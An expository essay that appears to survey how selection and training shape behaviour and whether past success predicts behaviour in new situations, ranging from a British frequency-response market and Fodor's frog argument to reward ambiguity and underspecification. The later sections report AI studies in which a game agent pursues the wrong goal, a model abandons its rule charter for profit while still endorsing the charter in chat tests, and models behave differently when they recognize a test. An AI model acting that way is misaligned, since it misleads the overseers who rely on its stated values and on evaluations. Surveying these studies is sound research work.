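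Britain created such a market on November 1, 2005. To keep the electricity grid running at close to 50 cycles per second, its operator, National Grid, pays power stations to stand ready to raise or cut their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Generators previously had to provide it at a fixed price, which averaged about £1.75 per megawatt-hour in October 2005. From November, they set their own price for each generating unit once a month. National Grid published the bids, so every firm could see what its rivals had charged. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows the market for its first six years, covering 130 generating units in 61 power stations owned by 29 firms.

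| Period | Average price (£ per megawatt-hour) | Units changing their bid each month | Typical size of a change (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | rose from 3.1 to 7.2 | 4 in 10 | 1 to 3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | fell to 4.8 | 3 in 10 | about 1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | stayed between 4.3 and 5.1 | 3 in 10 | about 0.5 |

At first the firms had little idea what to charge. Some bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market, some followed the leader, and others kept their bids unchanged for many months. Drax, the largest supplier, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from frequency response more than tripled within a year. Its rising bids pulled up the average price until two rivals, Seabank and Barking, undercut it. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its price again for two months, then lowered it when it saw that nobody followed.

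Prices settled almost entirely because the same firms learned and changed what they did. The number of active stations varied only between 53 and 61, and for the first four years the stations that were active throughout held a steady share of around 95 per cent of the market. The adjustment took three and a half to four years, or more than forty rounds of bidding.

The companies had favorable conditions for learning. Demand and the set of competitors were fairly stable until the middle of 2009, and the companies could survive a bad bid because their main business was selling electricity and frequency response was a sideline. If a change had threatened their main business, some of them might not have had four years to learn.

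Doraszelski and colleagues also tested which learning models best fit the firms' bids. In these models, a firm predicts its rivals' bids from their past bids and estimates from experience how sensitive National Grid is to price. While prices were falling, the learning models predicted bids noticeably better than a model that assumed firms were already in equilibrium, and the versions that fitted best gave more weight to rivals' recent behavior. After June 2009, the equilibrium model did about as well as the best learning models. Neither kind of model explains the experiments of the first sixteen months. The comparison also uses cost estimates that assume some rationality in the firms' late bids, so the equilibrium model's good fit in that period is weaker evidence than the price record.

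Conditions became less stable just as bidding settled down. Fuel prices rose, more stations became active, and in July 2010 National Grid almost doubled the amount of frequency response it bought under separate long-term contracts. But bids stayed close to their equilibrium levels. By then the firms had seen how National Grid and their rivals responded at prices from about 3 to 7 pounds, so they knew much more than which bid worked at a single price. These changes were also small compared with the creation of the market.

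How firms adjust can have lasting effects. In *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Pakes points out that a market may have several possible equilibria. A firm's best response depends on its competitor's opening move, so different opening moves can lead firms to settle into different patterns. In that case, knowing that firms will eventually behave as if they were maximizing isn't enough to predict what they will do.

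Other new markets have taken a similar time to settle, or have settled into less competitive behavior. Doraszelski and colleagues cite Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1998), who judged that the US market in pollution permits created by a 1990 law had become reasonably efficient within four years. They also cite Sweeting (2007), who found signs of tacit collusion between the two largest generators in the electricity market of England and Wales between 1995 and 2000.

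Selection probably played a larger role in American local telephone service, which Congress opened to competition in 1996. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) studied which local markets the new companies entered. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose markets with fewer competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao used such choices to estimate how well each manager anticipated what rivals would do, and the estimates helped predict which companies later succeeded. This estimated ability was higher after a shakeout had removed many of the entrants, as one would expect if selection had eliminated the poorer strategists, although the survivors may also have learned from experience.

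The Texas electricity spot market had not fully adjusted about two years after it was reorganized. The 2001 reorganization introduced an auction in which all successful bidders receive the same price. Doraszelski and colleagues report that Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) examined bids from 2001 to 2003 and found that firms with large stakes bid close to the optimum, while small firms deviated from it significantly. This is probably because a small seller gains little from better bids and may not recover the cost of hiring a trader to improve them. Its mistakes also cost too little to drive it out of business quickly.

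## What a trait was selected for when two properties always occurred together

Winter and Friedman agreed that profit decided which firms survived, but disagreed about what the survivors' behavior showed. In other cases, it is often unclear what decided survival. If two properties always occur together in the selecting environment, the survivors have both, and an observer can't tell from the survivors alone which property mattered. The observer may then agree that the survivors behave like maximizers without knowing what they maximize. This becomes a practical problem as soon as one property occurs without the other.

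### A toy that sorts balls

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrated the problem with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A closed cylinder contains several stacked discs, with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. When someone shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls fall to the bottom and the larger ones get stuck higher up. Balls of the same size also have the same color, so if the smallest are red, every ball at the bottom is both small and red.

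Sober would say that there was selection *of* small balls and *of* red balls, but selection only *for* smallness, because their size got the balls through the holes. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines both terms for organisms. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average (better at surviving and reproducing) than those without it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

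A trait can even spread while doing harm. If all the fast zebras in a herd are prone to a disease that the slow ones resist, and lions kill more zebras than the disease does, then susceptibility to the disease will become more common. Which traits spread alongside a useful one depends on the variation available to selection. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Salamon and Rayhawk give the example of white bones. Whiteness itself hardly affects fitness, but the bones with a useful structure happened to be white.

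The toy sorts by size, but someone who had watched it only with the original balls might think it sorts by color and wrongly expect a small green ball to stay near the top. They could easily avoid this mistake by opening the toy and looking at the holes.

### Fodor's argument about frogs

Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past its head. Philosophers have long argued about what the frog is snapping at. Some hoped evolution would settle the matter, since frogs have this reflex because it helped their ancestors catch flies.

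The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could determine which of two properties a trait was selected for if they always occurred together. Where exactly the same things are flies and dark dots, the two properties are coextensive, and a frog that snaps at dots catches just as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. Both kinds of snapping therefore have the same effect on fitness. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that any process that selects frogs that catch flies also selects frogs that catch dots. To say that frogs were selected for catching flies, one has to add a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in conditions that did not arise. Here, the claim is that selection would not have favored these frogs if most of the dots had been pellets.

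Fodor asked what could make such a claim true. When a grandmother breeds zinnias for the market, she selects for a high price even if the plants that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, because she has the price in mind. Natural selection has no intentions to settle which trait it selects for. General laws about which traits raise fitness might settle it instead, but Fodor thought there were none. Being large helps some animals and harms others, depending on nearly everything else about them and their surroundings. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini used the argument to attack the theory of natural selection as a whole.

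### Telling causes from correlates

Sober answered that "selection for" describes a cause, and that scientists know how to tell causes from things that merely accompany them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Sober (2010) suggests in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that one could stop hearts from pumping while keeping the noise, then muffle the noise while letting them pump, and see which change harms the animals. Geneticists similarly test two genes that always occur together by disabling each one separately and then both.

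Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this method elsewhere. They say we can find out whether the whiskey or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy by trying each without the other. Sober thinks they can't then reject the method for natural selection, since the question has the same form.

Sober also disputes the claim that there are no laws. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher published a model of the ratio of sons to daughters. It implies that if males outnumber females in a population that mates at random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. The model applies to any population that meets its conditions, including populations that have never existed. Fitness depends on circumstances, but Sober argues that this does not rule out laws, because the gravitational force on the earth also depends on the position and mass of every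 other body.

Fodor had conceded that there is a right answer for the toy, because its construction determines which balls can get through. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. In a reply to critics for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called it "preposterous" to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, or to say that science cannot discover it. They claimed only that the theory of natural selection cannot identify the cause.

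This answers most of the attack on evolutionary biology. We have no general theory of which ingredient of a drink makes people tipsy either, and we find out by experiment. But Fodor was right that a record of survivors is not enough to show which property was selected for. To find out, researchers have to separate the two properties or examine the mechanism that did the selecting. For traits whose rivals died out long ago, experiments on living animals provide only indirect evidence of what happened.

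### What sets off the frog's tongue

Experiments like Sober's could easily show that frogs benefit from the food in flies and not from their darkness, since a frog that ate only pellets would starve. We could then say with confidence that there was selection for catching food, but we still would not know what makes the tongue shoot out.

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the leopard frog's visual system, which cannot distinguish a fly from a bee or a pellet. The frog strikes at any small dark thing that passes at a certain distance and speed. The reflex spread through the population because flies are food, but darkness and movement trigger it in each frog.

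Several philosophers have used counterfactuals to argue that the signal in the frog's brain represents flies rather than dark dots. If dark dots had not been flies, they say, the reflex would never have evolved, whereas if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles. Artiga objects that this departs from Sober's method. Sober imagines balls of a different color in the same toy, but the red triangle example changes the frog as well as the flies. A real frog would starve in a pond full of flies that looked like red triangles. Also, the darkness of flies and their food value both contributed to the frogs' success, so a test that separates causes from correlates cannot choose between them.

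Artiga's question is what the frog represents, and he leaves it open. Predicting what the frog will do is easier. Someone who knows only that frogs were selected for catching food might expect the frog to ignore pellets, but someone who has studied its eyes will expect it to snap at them.

Selection for catching food can even favor a frog that doesn't distinguish food from pellets. Suppose a frog sees 1,000 small dark moving things in a season, of which 10 are pellets, and each wasted snap uses 1 unit of energy. If sharper vision would use an extra 50 units a season, the frog is better off with poor eyesight, which wastes only 10. If 100 of the 1,000 were pellets, sharper vision would save more energy than it used.

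### Reaction norms and cryptic variation

The biological equivalent of a decision rule is a reaction norm, the function from environments to phenotypes (observable traits, including behavior) for a given genotype. It includes environments that the organism has never met. For example, two varieties of a plant might both grow to 30 centimeters at any temperature from 10 to 25 degrees, but at 35 degrees one might still reach 30 centimeters while the other stops at 12. As long as summers stay below 25 degrees, this difference gives neither variety an advantage. Mutations that affect growth only at 35 degrees can therefore accumulate without selection removing the harmful ones.

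Such hidden differences are examples of cryptic genetic variation, which has little or no visible effect in ordinary conditions but shows up in others. One source is conditional neutrality, where a gene variant affects the phenotype in one environment but not in another. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* explains that a variant that had effects in every environment would always be exposed to selection, so a population would be more likely to lose it if it were harmful. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* proposes that cryptic variants should push traits in random directions in a novel environment, including harmful directions, because they have never been exposed to selection.

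Simulations support the idea that strong selection need not remove this variation. In *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013) let populations of simulated gene networks evolve under stabilizing selection, which penalizes departures from a favored phenotype. Stronger selection reduced the visible share of the genetic variation, but the cryptic variation persisted however strong the selection was, as we would expect from the formula for average profit.

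Evidence from living organisms also indicates that the effects of genes depend on the environment. Zan and Carlborg (2020), in *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, reanalyzed data on 4,390 strains from a yeast cross, each grown on 20 different media. They focused on 130 places in the genome where genes interact to affect growth. Changing the medium altered the interactions, the estimated effect of each place, and how much genetic variation showed up as differences in growth. A gene's measured effect on growth in one medium therefore did not reliably predict its effect in another.

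The protein Hsp90 provides a more direct example of hidden variation becoming visible. When Hsp90 levels fall, as they can under stress, fruit flies, zebrafish and the small plant *Arabidopsis* develop a variety of forms that do not appear in benign conditions, according to the review *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*.

A novel environment doesn't always have this effect. *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability* describes an experiment in which researchers raised northern and southern populations of a damselfly, each under the other's day length, which it had not experienced for thousands of generations. They found no general increase in genetic variation in the traits they measured, such as the timing of growth. A response that has never been under selection may still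 be orderly, because the organism produces it with the same mechanisms as its familiar responses.

Selection can also spread cryptic variants through their other effects. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traces part of the hidden variation in the development of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a gene called *nath-10*. The variant in the standard laboratory strain also changes how many sperm the worms make and how fast they lay eggs, and gives them a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. Selection on reproduction may therefore have spread a variant that also affects how the worms would develop in unusual conditions. The untested part of a reaction norm can thus include by-products of selection for something else as well as accumulated random changes.

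A population can benefit from hidden, or cryptic, variation even if many of its members don't. The same review describes an experiment on ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. Populations with a lot of cryptic variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times faster than populations with little. As with Alchian's travelers, the result supports a prediction about the population but not about any particular molecule.

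### Beer bottles, roads and milk

An evolutionary trap occurs when the environment changes and a cue that used to guide animals well leads them to harm their own survival or reproduction. In a well-known example, *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, shiny and brown, with small pits on their wing covers. The bottles were also shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps that reflected light in a similar way. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, two attracted males within half an hour. The beetles stayed on the bottles unless someone removed them.

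Before people left bottles in the bush, a male that approached any large, shiny, brown, dimpled object would nearly always have found a female. Males were selected for mating with females, but they responded to properties that a bottle could also have.

Mayflies make a comparable mistake when swarms of them lay eggs on dry asphalt roads. Young mayflies live in water, and the short-lived adults must lay their eggs there. They find water by its reflected light, which is horizontally polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Smooth, dark asphalt polarizes light in the same way. For *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (1998), György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics measured the light from roads and a nearby stream, and also laid out sheets of different materials. Far more mayflies gathered over shiny black plastic, which polarizes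 light strongly, than over shiny white plastic or aluminum foil.

The experiment with the sheets separates water from polarized light and shows which one attracts mayflies, just as opening the cylinder shows which property matters in the toy. Someone who knew only that mayflies need water to reproduce could not have predicted that they would lay eggs on a road, or that a darker, smoother road would attract more of them.

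Other animals have coped well with things their ancestors never met. In *The Opening of Milk Bottles by Birds* (1949), James Fisher and Robert Hinde collected reports of British tits that pecked through the caps of milk bottles on doorsteps and drank the cream. Tits often tear at bark to find insects, and it was partly luck that similar movements open a bottle. But a tit that opens a bottle gets cream at once and can learn to do it again, whereas the beetles stayed on the beer bottles even though they got nothing from them.

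The ability to learn may help birds more generally. In *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to have more recorded cases of feeding in new ways, which suggests that flexible behavior was part of the reason. Although a comparison between species can't show how a given bird will respond to a given novelty, this one shows that good performance in a new environment need not be an accident, at least for animals that can learn what works there.

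### Many objectives for the same behavior

Computer scientists meet the same ambiguity when they try to infer an agent's objective from its behavior. They usually describe the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and assume that the agent tries to maximize its total reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, points out that an agent's choices are always consistent with more than one reward function. For example, a function that gives zero reward for everything is consistent with any behavior, because no choice is then better than any other.

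Less trivial reward functions can also fit the same choices. Suppose an observer sees mayflies choose between ponds and meadows and wants to know what they are seeking. One hypothesis is that they get a reward of 1 for laying eggs in water. Another is that their reward equals the degree of polarization of the light. The rewards are as follows, with invented figures for the light.

| Surface | Reward for water | Reward for polarized light |
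|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1 | 0.5 |
| Meadow | 0 | 0.1 |
| Asphalt road | 0 | 0.7 |

The pond scores higher than the meadow whether the reward is for water or for polarized light, so the observer can't learn which reward is correct by watching that choice, even a million times. After someone builds a road, the pond still scores highest if the reward is for water, but the road scores highest if the reward is for polarized light.

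Mixtures of the two are also possible. If *w* is the weight on water and 1 − *w* the weight on polarized light, the pond is worth *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) and the road 0.7(1 − *w*), so the pond is better whenever *w* is more than one sixth. Every value of *w* from 0 to 1 fits the choices between ponds and meadows, but values below one sixth predict that the mayfly will lay its eggs on the road. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent that has only ever found a coin at the far end of a game level. The mayfly may be only an as-if maximizer that flies toward polarized light.

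Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied this ambiguity mathematically in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one, and they show that this can happen even with infinite data. The kind of data determines how much ambiguity remains, and whether it matters depends on how the inferred reward function will be used.

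A case in which the environment changes without anything new appearing in it illustrates both points. Every morning a courier chooses between a bridge and a longer road without knowing whether the bridge is open. It is open on 80 per cent of days. Under one reward function, he gets 10 for crossing the bridge on time, 0 for getting stuck there, and 7 for taking the road. The bridge averages 8, so he takes it. Under another, he likes the bridge itself and gets 8 for going that way, whether or not it is open, and 7 for the road, so he again takes the bridge. The bridge's average advantage is 1 in both cases, so even if he makes occasional mistakes, and makes them more often when the options are closer in value, his choices would not show which function he has.

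If repairs then close the bridge on half of all days, going to the bridge is worth only 5 under the first function, so he should take the road. Under the second it is still worth 8, so he should keep going to the bridge. Either function predicts his route while the bridge keeps its old schedule, but only the right one predicts it during repairs. Observing him for more mornings on the old schedule would not show which function is right. Asking him whether he would rather cross on time or get stuck would help, because only a courier with the second function would have no preference.

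## What makes a situation novel

A useful definition of "novel" has to pick out the changes that weaken the inference from past success. If it means different in any respect, every situation is novel, and Winter's objection would rule out all prediction. A bakery that opens tomorrow opens on a date that has never occurred before, but nobody doubts its bread for that reason. The courier's case involved a change that did matter. When repairs closed his bridge on half of all days, he still had the same bridge and the same road to choose from. Only the frequency of closures changed, but that was enough to make two accounts of his behavior give different predictions, though they had agreed every morning before.

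Four changes do so.

| What changes | A firm | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| How often familiar situations occur | The price of bread settles at 10, which a bakery used to see one day in a thousand | A spam filter goes to a user who gets far more advertising than the people whose mail trained it |
| How familiar features combine | A factory that has met high wages and slumps separately meets both at once | A program has always found that obeying its rules was also the most profitable choice, and now has to choose between them |
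| Whether the situation had any probability before | The price falls to 5 in an industry where it never went below 6 | A program that reads eye photographs gets pictures from a type of camera absent from its training |
| What an action leads to | A shop that used to gain customers by cutting prices finds that a rival now matches every cut | A user wants the newsletters that everyone in the training data marked as spam |

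A new combination, such as high wages during a slump, also lies outside the support (the set of situations that had some probability during selection or training) if the two could never have occurred together before. It has its own row because the factory has already faced high wages and slumps separately, and a rule that handles wages and demand separately may still work when they coincide. New combinations are also easy to miss. Suppose high wages and slumps each occur in half of all years but never in the same year. If they then become independent, someone tracking wages and demand separately would notice no change, because each still occurs in half of all years, even though a quarter of years now have both and a quarter have neither.

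### A limit on error when frequencies change

If only the frequencies change, past success still limits how badly a system can do. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in training, *q*(*x*) its probability in use, and *e*(*x*) the system's chance of making an error in it. Suppose that no situation is more than *w* times as likely in use as in training, so that *q*(*x*) ≤ *w* · *p*(*x*) for every *x*. Multiplying both sides by *e*(*x*) and adding up over all situations gives

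Σ *q*(*x*) · *e*(*x*) ≤ *w* · Σ *p*(*x*) · *e*(*x*).

The left side is the average error in use, and the sum on the right is the average error in training. With a training error of 0.1 per cent and a *w* of 10, the error in use is therefore at most 1 per cent. It reaches that limit if all the errors fall in situations that have become ten times as common. (Training error here means the average over everything that training might have drawn. Developers estimate it from held-out data, examples that they set aside and don't train on, because a network can simply memorize the others.)

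The inequality also applies to losses of money. The card on the bakery's wall cost its owner an average of 0.008 a day when the price was 10 on one day in a thousand. If the price settles at 10, *w* is 1,000 and the limit is 8 a day, exactly what the card then costs.

The limit quickly becomes useless as situations combine more features. If ten independent features each become twice as common, a situation that has all ten becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. The limit on error in use is then 1,024 times the training error, so even a training error of 0.1 per cent allows any error rate in use.

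The limit also holds only if every situation in use had some chance of appearing in training and its right answer has stayed the same. Suppose 2 per cent of situations in use had no chance of appearing in training, while the rest still satisfy the limit with a *w* of 10. The training results don't rule out an error in every one of those 2 per cent, so the limit rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

An average error rate of 3 per cent may not be tolerable, because some errors do more harm than others. If an error does 1 unit of harm in a familiar situation and 1,000 units outside the support, then at the limit familiar errors do an average of 0.01 units of harm per situation and the others do 20. The 2 per cent of situations that are unfamiliar would account for 99.95 per cent of the harm.

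This is a worst case. A system may still be right every time outside the support, just as the owner who did the arithmetic each morning was right when the price was 10.

### When the right answer may change

The second condition fails if the right answer in a familiar situation changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that covers this case too. They consider a program that sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and other mail. It learns from a source domain with many labeled examples (examples that come with the right answer) and then works in a target domain with few or none. For any rule *h* that the program could learn, and leaving out a correction for the size of the samples,

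target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + *D* + *λ*.

Two rules the program could learn may disagree at different rates in the source and the target. *D* is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. *λ* is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve.

The proof is short. Let *h*\* be the rule with that lowest total.

1. In the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
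2. They disagree in the target at most *D* more often than in the source.
3. In the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the source error of *h*, plus *D*, plus both errors of *h*\*, which together make *λ*.

Winter's objection appears in this formula as a large *D*. If two of the available rules agree throughout the source but disagree in 30 per cent of the target, *D* is at least 0.3, and a perfect record in the source doesn't guarantee a target error below 30 per cent. Developers can estimate *D* without knowing the right answers in the target. They collect unlabeled examples from both domains and train a second program to tell them apart, and the better it does, the larger *D* is.

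*λ* can't be estimated this way, because it depends on the right answers in the target. Suppose newsletters make up 20 per cent of everyone's mail, and a new user wants them although the people who trained the filter marked them as spam. The two collections of mail look identical, so *D* is zero. But however a filter classifies a newsletter, it will be wrong for either the old users or the new one, so *λ* is 20 per cent. A filter that was perfect for the old users will misjudge a fifth of the new user's mail, and more training data from the old users would not reveal this. Ben-David and colleagues expect such differences to be small in practice because people generally agree about what spam is. This assumption about the target is reasonable for email, but the source data cannot confirm it.

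### Equal scores and different behavior

These limits allow rules with equal training results to behave very differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens with ordinary training methods. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data.

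One of the simpler examples given by D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects *β* others per day at first and stays infectious for *T* days on average, so early infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*T* per day. A growth rate of 0.2 fits both a *β* of 0.3 with a *T* of 10 days and a *β* of 0.7 with a *T* of 2 days. Early case counts are nearly the same under both pairs of values, but at the peak about 30 per cent of the population is infectious under the first pair and less than 5 per cent under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, the forecast depended on the value of *T* at which the search happened to start.

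They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard program for classifying photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

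In medicine and language, too, copies of a program that performed similarly on a standard test differed more when tested in other ways. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Copies of BERT, an early language model, were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

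D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. One example of such a mismatch is a diagnostic program that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors sometimes draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. Since the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, every copy trained for accuracy on such pictures should use it and do badly on skin without ink. Copies from an underspecified procedure can fail in different ways, and some may be sound. Choosing a sound one need not reduce accuracy in training.

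More recent work finds the same effect in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones, so counting the brackets gave the same answer as checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some of the networks accepted nearly all such strings, as a counting rule would, and others rejected most of them. A small third group went by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule they could not have been using in training because it gives the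 wrong answer for half of the incorrect training strings.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented setting where the model assigns ships to trade routes. One version of a model first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit always favored the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Since both versions had trained on the same examples, the difference came from the earlier documents.

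When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit above the charter, the first version followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In routine chat tests, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so those tests did not distinguish two models that behaved very differently when the motives conflicted. The setting is fictional, and the researchers caution that their methods may not match those of the leading AI companies.

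Other evidence suggests that random seeds matter less for some kinds of behavior. *PolyPythias* (2025) examines 50 training runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and finds that training is highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that models trained with different seeds agree sooner and more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones, as one would expect if training constrains behavior in proportion to how often a situation comes up. Larger models also return to closer agreement late in training, while smaller ones do not, so results from small networks may overstate how much seeds matter.

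Commercial models can also face new combinations of familiar principles that conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values developers want their models to respect. Twelve leading models prioritized these values differently, and where they disagreed most, they broke their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Models from different companies also differ in their training data, so this disagreement doesn't measure underspecification alone.

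### Raw inputs and the features a system uses

Whether a situation lies outside the support depends on how we describe it. Almost no photograph matches an earlier one pixel for pixel, yet programs routinely recognize cats in new photographs. One can therefore argue that trained systems respond to features, such as the shape of an ear, and that a picture with new pixels may contain only familiar features.

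The limit on error supports this reply provided that the system's action and the right action both depend only on certain features. Whether the system errs then depends only on those features too, so one can apply the limit to the frequencies of features rather than raw inputs. This can only lower *w*, because the probability of a feature is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that have it. For example, if a new camera gives every picture a yellow tint, and neither the program's answer nor the disease depends on tint, the pictures aren't novel in any way that affects the program's errors.

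Both halves of the condition are necessary. The card in the bakery only separates prices under 5 from all others. By that classification, a price of 10 is as familiar as a price of 6, so the owner bakes six trays without hesitation. But the best output is different at the two prices.

An AI agent trained on the video game CoinRun seems to have the same problem. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. It asked mostly at the wall and rarely when it reached the coin. They also tried a program that looks for anomalies in the agent's internal state, but it did no better than asking for help at random.

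To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the levels with moved coins to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the screen image called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal state called 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. A moved coin makes the situation new to anyone watching the screen, but the situation may still be familiar to the agent. Knowing which features a system uses helps to predict what it will do, but judging whether it will do the right thing also requires knowing which features success depends on.

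Researchers can sometimes identify the relevant features before the test. Li and colleagues studied attention, which is how strongly a Transformer draws on each part of its input. In some of their networks, certain components singled out the points in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks that did this on familiar strings usually later rejected strings whose brackets were in the wrong order. But Li and colleagues already knew which rules to look for and had tested many similar networks on unfamiliar strings. The attention patterns also need not cause the behavior. When the researchers disabled attention in networks with one type of these components, the networks followed the nesting rule more often.

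Researchers are still studying such predictions for current language models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines when training on data that expresses some values changes behavior that expresses others. It also cites a finding that Claude, Anthropic's language model, expresses noticeably different values when people prompt it in different languages. The language evidently affects the answer, even though a translator might regard the prompts as the same question. Wider testing can reveal such dependencies, unless the model recognizes the test, because the test is then a different situation from use.

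### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered the problem of changed relations when they used statistical models to advise governments. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no reason to trust their predictions about a change of policy. The models consist of relations, such as the one between taxes and investment, that summarize people's decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, so it can also change the relations in the model.

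His example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the effect can be. If a machine costs 100 and loses 15 per cent of its value each year, and interest is 14 per cent, then owning it for a year without a credit costs 114 for the price and interest, minus the 85 it is still worth, or 29. Now suppose the government pays 10 per cent of the price.

| | Price with interest | Value after a year | Cost of the year | Saving |
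|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 114 | 85 | 29 | |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Credit for this year only | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 | 11.4 |

A permanent credit keeps new machines cheap, which lowers the value of the used machine. With a temporary credit, new machines cost 100 again next year, so the firm gains almost four times as much by buying now. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. The ratio exceeds four because firms also put off buying in years without the credit, in case it returns. For a credit that comes and goes very often, he put the ratio at about seven.

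The firm gets the same 10 per cent credit in every case. An economist could have thousands of observations of firms responding to permanent credits of this size and still underestimate the response to a temporary one by a factor of several.

Lucas proposed that economists estimate how decisions depend on the rule the government follows. He thought they could do this for rules that people understand and that stay in force, but warned that the American investment credit of 1962 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess accurately, because the policy was so new and nobody could be sure what rule firms thought lay behind it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that later critics used the argument against Lucas's own strategy, and proposes that economists also model how governments choose their policies. Keynesian economists questioned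 how much the critique explained in practice, especially whether changes of this kind had caused the rise in both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s.

Lucas assumed that firms choose the best action under each policy, the sort of assumption Winter questioned. If every firm followed a fixed rule of spending a tenth of its revenue on machines, the new credit would not change the old relation between revenue and investment. The relation changes only if firms take the credit into account, and their record under a single policy may not show whether they would. Success under many different policies would be better evidence, and researchers have tried to establish how much it shows by proving theorems about agents that cope with many environments.

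## Whether varied environments select for general optimizers

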